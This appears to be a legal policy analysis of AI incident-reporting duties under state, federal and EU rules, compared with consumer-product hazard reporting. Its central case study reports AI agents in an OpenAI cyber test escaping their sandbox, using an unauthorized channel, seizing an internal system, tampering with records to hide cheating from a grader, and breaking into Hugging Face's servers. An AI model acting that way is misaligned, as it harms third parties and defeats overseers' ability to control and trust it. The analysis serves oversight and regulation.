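Only the fourth can apply without actual harm, and it has several conditions. The developer also has to judge whether the deception shows a "materially increased" risk, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't.

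The threshold for catastrophic harm is very high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

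Section 1 gave the example of criminals using a model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the criminals closely directed the attack, SB 53 would probably not require a report, even if several patients died. Nobody would have stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the model would have acted under human supervision.

The same problem is clearer when a model's weights are stolen. Suppose a developer discovers that thieves have copied a model that can help design a biological weapon. If nobody has been injured, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to file an incident report. The special rule for imminent danger doesn't require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

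The list of reportable incidents does not include the discovery of a dangerous capability. If an evaluation shows that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the developer has found a hazard but has no incident to report. This is odd, because the California legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

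New York's and Illinois's laws closely follow California's. New York amended RAISE before it took effect, and the final version shares some of SB 53's key definitions, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its wording on deception, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is almost identical to California's. The Illinois law adopts substantially the same core requirements as the other two, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

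### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The states differ more clearly on how fast a developer must report and to whom:

| State | In force | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

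The Illinois dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin on January 1, 2028.

A developer that discovered an incident on Monday, November 2, 2026, would have until Tuesday, November 17, to report it under California's rule. A 72-hour limit would expire on Thursday, November 5. In California and New York, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

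What starts the reporting period matters more than its stated length. California allows 15 days and the CPSC 24 hours, but a company with an unclear complaint can take up to 23 calendar days to report under the CPSC's rules, as section 3 showed. The CPSC starts counting when a company receives information that *might* point to a hazard, while SB 53 starts counting when the developer discovers an incident. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" or treat the developer as knowing what a diligent inquiry would have found, so a developer that investigated slowly could argue that it had not discovered anything yet.

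Illinois handles this better. Its 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough facts to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is much closer to the CPSC's standard, although the belief must still be about an event that has already happened.

The reports can be very short. California requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a matching list in Illinois. A short list makes sense for a first notice, but none of the three includes the date when the developer first learned of the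 problem. California also doesn't require anything like the CPSC's full report. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. The law does not count each day of delay as a new violation. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large developers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of RAISE and $3 million for later ones.

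### Summaries of risks from internal use

SB 53's second duty gets less attention but is closer to a hazard report. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Developers often use their strongest models this way, for instance to write code, before anyone outside has access.

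This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. If a developer assessed an unreleased model and concluded that it might evade oversight inside the company, the summary should include that conclusion. The developer's published safety plan, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", must also cover how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

The weakness is timing, because summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the state. A developer that made an alarming discovery on January 5 could wait until the end of March to mention it, in a summary that condenses a quarter's work. Section 15(b) would require a report about an equally clear hazard by the next working day.

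The duty also covers only risks from internal *use*. A developer might find that a model could help terrorists but conclude that its own staff can use it safely. It could reasonably argue that this finding belongs in the transparency report it must publish when it releases the model. That report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. But if the developer never released the model, it would never have to publish the report, and someone could still steal the weights.

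### What is known about compliance

The public knows almost nothing about how well developers comply with SB 53's reporting duties. Incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and its first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

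Readers may learn little about compliance even from that report. A report of no incidents could mean that no model caused serious harm, that developers failed to report, or that worrying events fell outside the definition. There will probably be few incidents, so the office may also struggle to describe one in useful detail without identifying the company.

The best evidence so far of what AI developers must report is an incident that did not trigger a report. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped the test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a California state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reported that state officials at the hearing acknowledged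 the limits of California's current rules. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. On August 22, the company asked California to strengthen the law by adding monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI had good reason to look cooperative after such an embarrassing incident, but the request still matters because it concerns the stage of development at which its own test went wrong.

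Some of the legislators behind the state laws have also sought action beyond what those laws require. On September 4, California senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling on AI companies to form a voluntary safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they described the models' behavior as a "warning shot". Their request for a pact suggests that their laws don't fully cover the problem.

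### A federal bill that covers dangerous capabilities

Members of Congress proposed several reporting duties in 2026. The one most like section 15(b) is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on June 25, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* records. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. The list includes:

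- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist being shut down;
- theft of weights, or an attempted theft that had a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- capabilities that could materially help people acquire or use weapons such as biological or nuclear ones;
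- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security; and
- near misses that only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented from becoming a serious incident.

None of these requires an injury. The word "could" has much the same effect here as in section 15(b). The near-miss trigger goes further than the federal order on driving software, which covers only actual crashes.

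The bill also excludes less evidence from tests than SB 53 does. Both exclude deceptive behavior that appears in a test designed to provoke it. But under the bill, the developer would still have to report the behavior if the model is in production use or if the behavior suggests that the model would act similarly in deployment. The triggers for dangerous capabilities have no exclusion for test results.

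Developers would have to state when they discovered the information, as medical device makers already do. The Secretary could inspect records and compel testimony. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so the total could pass the CPSC's $17.15 million cap on the ninth day.

The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the duty covers. The bill would not displace state laws on incident reporting, but it would stop states from releasing the federal reports under their own public records laws.

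### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released a discussion draft in June that would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft had supporters in both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

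In July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 but drops the requirement of death or injury for unauthorized access to weights and for loss of control, so only one of the four would require harm. The developer in the earlier example would have to report the stolen weights within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the theft had occurred.

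The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The term might cover every time a model gets past a restriction in a test, or only cases in which the developer cannot stop the model. The ambiguity matters because a developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to report.

Under the bill, a dangerous capability alone would still not be a critical safety incident. The bill would instead address capabilities through outside checks. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to records, staff and systems. The organization's work would cover models the developer uses only internally.

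The verification organization would have seven days to tell the developer and the government if new information or an "emergent" capability convinced it that its earlier favorable assessment no longer held. This is a kind of hazard report, but the outside verifier files it instead of the company, so it would not rely on a developer to report against its own interest. However, the verifier would first have to learn about the capability, and the developer would be paying the verifier.

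The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An incident report could lead to a suspension, much as a report to the CPSC can lead to a recall. SB 53 grants no similar power.

### Which bills would displace state law?

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

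One national deadline would be simpler for developers than three state deadlines, and the federal triggers are better in most respects. But the bill could leave a gap of up to six months in which states can't enforce their reporting rules and the federal system for receiving reports isn't ready. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to create that system, while the section displacing state law has no delayed start date.

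The word "new" may also cause a dispute, since California could argue that SB 53 is an existing obligation and so survives. The sponsor's summary weakens that argument, but the bill could easily be made clearer.

Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, though members can reintroduce it.

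### The EU and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for major disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum per violation. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is less certain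 how far the reporting duty covers incidents inside the laboratory.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might discover a test result that a developer had kept to itself, but hiring an auditor does not oblige the developer to report the auditor's findings to the government.

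### How the AI rules compare with section 15(b)

The table compares section 15(b) with the two federal bills and California's SB 53, which represents the state laws because their triggers are so similar.

| | Section 15(b) | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | In force | Bill | Bill |
| **Trigger** | Broken safety rule, possible hazardous defect or unreasonable risk | Three kinds of harm, or dangerous deception | Dangerous behavior or capabilities, theft of weights, near misses | Catastrophic harm, unauthorized access to weights, loss of control or dangerous deception |
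| **How sure?** | Information reasonably supports the conclusion | Developer discovers an incident | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Facts that establish a reasonable belief |
| **Ordinary deadline** | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| **Unreleased models or products?** | No | Yes | Yes, if Commerce's rules cover the model | Yes |
| **Recipient** | CPSC | Office of Emergency Services | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
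| **Maximum civil penalty** | $120,000 per violation, $17.15 million per related series | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $2 million per day | $1 million per day |

SB 53 mostly leaves out hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. Section 15(b) covers those hazards, but only in products already on the market. Simply copying it would therefore lose the AI laws' valuable coverage of products before they reach the market.

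A threshold based on computing power could also leave a gap, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, and a dangerous model could fall below 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act uses the same number but would let Commerce only raise it, so Commerce could exempt models that had become routine but couldn't extend the duty to smaller models that had become dangerous.

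### Should the triggers be wider?

A reasonable argument for narrow triggers like California's is that a developer can recognize a death far more easily than it can judge whether a model's ability to write attack code "could" pose a serious risk. Clear triggers also make late reports easier to punish. The federal order on driving software uses crashes as its trigger for this reason.

Broad triggers could also produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's models carry out 100 million coding tasks a week, and in one task in a million a model tries to get around a restriction. That would be 100 incidents a week from one company. The AI Incident Reporting Act sets no minimum severity for this kind of behavior, so each incident might be reportable, even if the model only edited a file it was supposed to leave alone. A small government office could easily miss an important report among them.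 The bill tells Commerce to minimize unnecessary reporting but leaves Commerce to decide how.

The capability triggers have a similar problem. The strongest models of 2026 can already find and exploit flaws in software. If a report is due whenever a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks, nearly every new frontier model might qualify, and the reports could become a formality.

These arguments justify drafting the triggers carefully, but not waiting for injuries. Theft of a model's weights is rare, easy to recognize and potentially irreversible, so requiring developers to report it immediately would be inexpensive and create little paperwork. The same is true of a serious loss of control, provided the law defines it. In both cases a government can do far more before the harm than after it, and the FRONTIER Act is clearly better than SB 53 on this point.

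Capabilities are harder to cover, but a law could require developers to report some worrying results without requiring them to report all of them. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A legislature could require a prompt report whenever a model crosses one of those thresholds, even if the developer doesn't plan to release the model. The developer would then know in advance what it had to report, but it would also have a reason to set its thresholds too high.

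## Would a product-style duty have covered the OpenAI test breach of July 2026?

If section 15(b) had applied to AI developers as written, it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because the model that did most of the damage was never for sale and the breach exposed data without injuring anyone. But the CPSC's rules on how sure a company must be before it reports, and on what it is presumed to know, fit the case well. If a law had applied those rules to models in testing, OpenAI would have had good reason to contact a regulator before its agents broke into another company's systems.

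### What happened, and when

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure this accurately and intended to keep the models off the internet. Instead, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers.

The agents ran on two models. OpenAI had released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) described as never intended for public release.

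The dates below come mainly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized channel to communicate, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the test need not stop |
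| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal system |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
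| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

On August 26, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter statement that they "should have". This difference in wording would matter to a regulator deciding whether a company had been diligent.

### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could cover the breach.

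In the remarks Mission Local reported, the state official who said the breach "did not meet the threshold" did not explain which part of that test it failed. A spokesperson for his office told the outlet only that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the deception test and finds the answer much less clear.

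**Did the models use deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring?** The models bypassed restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August report partly answers this. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work to hide the cheating from the automated grader, and their written reasoning was explicit about this. The attempts did not change the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors saw, and OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers. One could argue that misleading a developer's grader is deceiving the developer, or that it isn't, because a grader only marks tests and is not a safety control. The case for deception is still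 stronger than it was when the state official spoke on August 10, more than two weeks before OpenAI published this evidence.

The breach seems to fall outside SB 53's exclusion for tests, which covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. As Arnold and Llerena note, OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but that reading seems too broad.

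**Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight can make a risk catastrophic under SB 53, and these agents carried one out. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no new danger.

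The state's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of this last element. But a developer has to decide all three elements for itself before the state receives a report. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require these answers first, because incident reports are supposed to provide the information needed to reach them.

### Was there a product on the market?

Even if an AI model counted as a consumer product, Section 15(b) would not cover the prototype, because OpenAI never sold it or offered it to anyone. The EU's reporting rules may also fail to cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

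GPT-5.6 Sol is a better candidate for such a duty. Agents running on it took part in the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that it had tested Sol without the safeguards its customers get. If a mower company tested an engine with the blade guard removed, an accident would be little evidence of a defect in the mowers it sells.

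OpenAI has some evidence for this defense. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup. But if a model attacked infrastructure in one run in 100 without these safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, a million similar runs by customers would still produce about 100 attacks. The mower company would also have to consider owners who remove the guard, because the CPSC takes foreseeable misuse into account.

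### Was the product defective?

The models' disregard for the limits of the task is a much better candidate for the flaw than their skill at hacking, because OpenAI wanted to measure that skill. As KQED put it, the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building".

OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of their environment that they were supposed to leave alone, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype. This suggests a design flaw, which could count as a defect under Part 1115 even if OpenAI had built the model as it intended.

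OpenAI could also blame the test. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized channel were among those 198. This explains the behavior but doesn't excuse the product, because customers will also set impossible tasks by accident. A model that responds by breaking into someone else's computers has failed in a foreseeable situation.

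The finding about training concerns the prototype, though, and OpenAI published much less about how Sol came to behave as it did. A regulator would need to know whether the two models shared the flaw before it could call the product on sale defective.

### Could it have hurt anyone?

The analogy fails most clearly on the definition of injury. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which is a serious breach but not an injury under that definition.

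The word "could" slightly strengthens the case that the duty would have applied. An agent that breaks into one company's servers to get test answers might break into a hospital's for an equally narrow reason, and patients might suffer. But almost any security flaw could lead to an injury through enough intermediate steps, and nothing in these tests pointed to a hospital. A company that didn't report the breach for these reasons would have a reasonable defense.

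The result changes completely if "injury" includes serious damage to other people's computer systems. The three features that make a defect a substantial hazard would then all be present:

- *Pattern.* Agents reached the internet without permission in May and again in July, after OpenAI had made repairs.
- *Number.* About 1,200 agents found the unauthorized channel and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.
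- *Severity.* The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Legislators could therefore keep most of this test for AI, but they would have to rewrite the definition of harm.

### When did OpenAI know enough?

According to OpenAI's account of July 5, an internal team had seen agents using the unauthorized channel and reaching the internet in late May. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the channel or understand its significance. The CPSC's rule on imputed knowledge addresses this kind of gap. The CPSC would not accept the leaders' ignorance as an excuse if the team in May could understand the significance of what it had seen. It ordinarily allows five working days for such information to move through a company, far less than the time that passed here.

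The June 27 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI's agents had not attacked Hugging Face at that point. Taken alone, the alert resembles the first vague complaint about a folding stool, so OpenAI could have investigated before reporting.

But a diligent investigation of the alert would have asked whether anyone had seen similar behavior before, and the team from May could have said that it had. The investigation might also have found that agents in other tests that month had used other people's publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that the late-May activity led to the July breach. Still, the situation seems to have been clear by July 5, when staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system.

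OpenAI was able to tell outsiders quickly. On July 6 it notified the maker of a software package about a security flaw that the agents had exploited. But no law required it to tell a regulator what the agents had done.

Outsiders still can't determine exactly who knew what. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, investigated with OpenAI's permission, but they examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated the problem or fixed it.

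Unlike SB 53's short report, a section 15(b) report would have had to include a chronology starting with the first relevant information, which here dates from May. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents earlier and how quickly it had warned those affected. OpenAI answered much of this in its August report, but it wrote that report voluntarily and chose what to include.

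Investigators can also demand documents after a breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states have asked it to preserve records, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### The deadlines side by side

The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if that rule had covered the event. July 20 is the most favorable starting date for OpenAI, because that is when it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

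| Rule | From the June 27 alert | From the July 5 finding | From July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(b), clear information: 24 hours | June 29 | July 6 | July 21 |
| FRONTIER Act: 72 hours | June 30 | July 8 | July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: 7 days | July 4 | July 12 | July 27 |
| SB 53: 15 days | July 12 | July 20 | August 4 |
| Section 15(b), unclear information: up to 16 working days | July 21 | July 27 | Does not apply, since the information was clear |

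The CPSC's deadlines exclude weekends and holidays. June 27 was a Saturday, so the 24 hours would have run through Monday, June 29. Independence Day also fell on a Saturday, so the federal holiday was Friday, July 3, according to a list published by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana. If July 3 had counted as a working day, the 16 working days would have ended on July 20.

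Counting from June 27, the three shortest deadlines all fall before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. SB 53's deadline falls in the middle of the attack. The CPSC's outer limit falls on the day OpenAI made its public disclosure, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

Counting from July 20, OpenAI appears to have disclosed the breach promptly. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Depending on when the duty began, OpenAI either met the strictest deadline in the table or missed it by about three weeks.

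The CPSC's way of counting time suits physical products better than software. A stool with a weak latch injures people one at a time, over months, while Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The attack also began on a Saturday, which the CPSC would not have counted. A rule for AI should count calendar time, and two weeks is too long for an investigation when the models under investigation are still running.

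Neither federal bill was law on June 27, and it is uncertain whether either would have applied. Representative Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act only two days earlier. That bill would require reports when models try to get around safeguards, which fits what OpenAI's staff had seen, but it would have applied only if the Department of Commerce had chosen to cover the prototype. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have had 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to Capitol Releases.

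Of the FRONTIER Act's reporting triggers, "loss of control" is the most likely to cover the breach, but the Act does not define the term. OpenAI has described the breach as a warning that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which suggests it might not have classed the breach as one.

A report on June 29 might have prompted little government action, since California could not have used SB 53 to stop the test. It would probably have had more effect inside OpenAI. On June 27, on-call staff could decide by themselves to continue the evaluation. If a senior officer had needed to sign the report, someone would have had to explain the problem to that officer, and OpenAI might have been slower to restart the tests on July 7.

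Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like this, could allow a more relaxed timetable so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. Where fast reporting would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later. The CPSC already works much like this, and a notice of a few lines would hardly have distracted OpenAI's engineers.

### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's request

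Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

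Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach first. OpenAI followed once it had made the connection, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Perhaps they found theirs only because OpenAI's case prompted them to look, or they may have known earlier and seen no reason to speak. Without a duty to report, outsiders can't tell which, or how many other incidents there have been. Product regulators can usually count on injured customers to complain, but a small company hacked by an AI agent may never find out who did it, or even that it happened.

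In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

This proposal would fix two of the problems with the product analogy, since it covers unreleased models and treats harm to data as serious. But OpenAI's published wording calls for monitoring, and a developer can monitor its models closely without telling anyone what it finds.

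Monitoring also costs more than reporting. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. A duty to report would add comparatively little cost, because a developer that already monitors its models would only have to pass on what it had seen.

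Even then, the focus on third parties would leave a gap. The conduct that OpenAI's staff found on July 5 took place inside the company's own network, so OpenAI could have argued that no third party was at risk yet, but its agents were inside Hugging Face six days later.

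## Can a dangerous capability found in testing count as a defect?

A dangerous capability is hard to classify as a defect, because a model that has one may be working exactly as its developer hoped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored the limits of their task, which most people would call a fault. But a model could stay within its task, do what its testers ask and turn out to be very good at breaking into power stations. A government would want to know about that capability even though nothing had failed.

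The knife in Part 1115 raises a similar problem, since the sharpness that makes it dangerous is also what lets it cut. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) excuses the knife only "insofar as the sharpness of its blade is concerned", so a knife with a loose handle could still be defective.

An AI developer could argue that its model is like the knife. A model that can find software flaws for a criminal can also find them for the software's owner, and it would be hard to train a model to help only the owner. The argument is weaker for some other capabilities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to limit a model's help with biological weapons, such as leaving certain papers out of its training data or training it to refuse particular tasks. If a developer could do this and keep the model nearly as useful for ordinary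 biology, the capability would be more like the conductive material in the CPSC's kite, which the maker could have replaced.

A model could also do much more harm than a knife. A knife can hurt only the people within reach, so its usefulness easily outweighs the risk. A model's help with millions of routine tasks is far harder to weigh against a small chance that it helps someone start an epidemic. The developer is a poor judge of that balance because it earns the revenue while strangers bear most of the risk.

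Legislators could treat the capability itself as the hazard, look for the defect in the safeguards around it, or drop the idea of a defect and list the findings that developers must report.

### Treating the capability as the hazard

Product law already has room for a duty to report a dangerous capability regardless of safeguards, because a company must report an unreasonable risk of serious injury even if it can't identify a defect. The best argument for such a duty is that the capability can remain when the safeguards fail or are removed. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer might weaken its own safeguards by mistake in an update. Testers can also measure a capability partway through training, before anyone has built the safeguards, so the developer could report it early.

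Deciding when a capability is dangerous enough to report is difficult. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, companies, universities and other organizations for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Many independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead to too many reports from companies afraid of being punished for silence, and too few from companies unsure whether the law would protect them if they spoke.

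One way to narrow the duty is to ask how much a model adds to what people could already do. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report evidence of "marginal improvements" over methods that don't use AI. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a reportable change, even if the small changes added up to a large one. Several experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about this kind of gradual increase. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what a skilled person can do without AI, would avoid the problem.

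### Looking for the defect in the safeguards

A failed safeguard fits the ordinary meaning of "defect" much better. A developer may train its model to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. If a user gets past both, the safeguards have failed. The closest comparison in Part 1115 is the garage fan that doesn't switch on when it should.

Under this approach, high capability alone doesn't imply that something is wrong with a model. The approach also deals sensibly with misuse. The CPSC expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a developer can foresee that criminals will try to trick its model.

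However, if only a failed safeguard counts as a defect, a dangerous capability found in a model without safeguards would not count. Early in training, the developer may not have built any yet, and testers often switch them off to see what a model can do without them. A developer that promised very little protection would also have few failures to report.

Persistent attackers can get past almost any safeguard, so the law would have to allow some rate of failure. The right rate depends on what the model can do. If a model can't provide useful information about weapons, it hardly matters that people can bypass its safeguards against discussing them. Legislators therefore can't set a standard for safeguards without considering capability.

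### Replacing the defect with a list

A list of reportable cases would avoid the argument about whether the model is defective. The CPSC does this on a small scale with its list of products "deemed" to be substantial hazards, which the eCFR reproduces. For AI, the list might include any case where a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in infrastructure software without human help. The AI Incident Reporting Act takes a similar approach.

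The list would make reporting faster, because an employee could compare a test result with it in an afternoon. The company could also report the result without admitting that anything was wrong with the model.

But a list can quickly go out of date. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues included signs of long-term planning among the dangerous capabilities that developers could report. By 2026, companies were selling coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks as a normal feature. Read literally, that entry would now cover nearly every frontier model. A list can also miss dangerous capabilities discovered after it is written.

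A list still requires some judgment, since many entries need a word like "materially" to exclude trivial cases. A regulator could revise the entries every year and add a general duty to report any other unreasonable risk. That duty would be vague, but developers would have to apply it only to unfamiliar findings.

### One test result under three triggers

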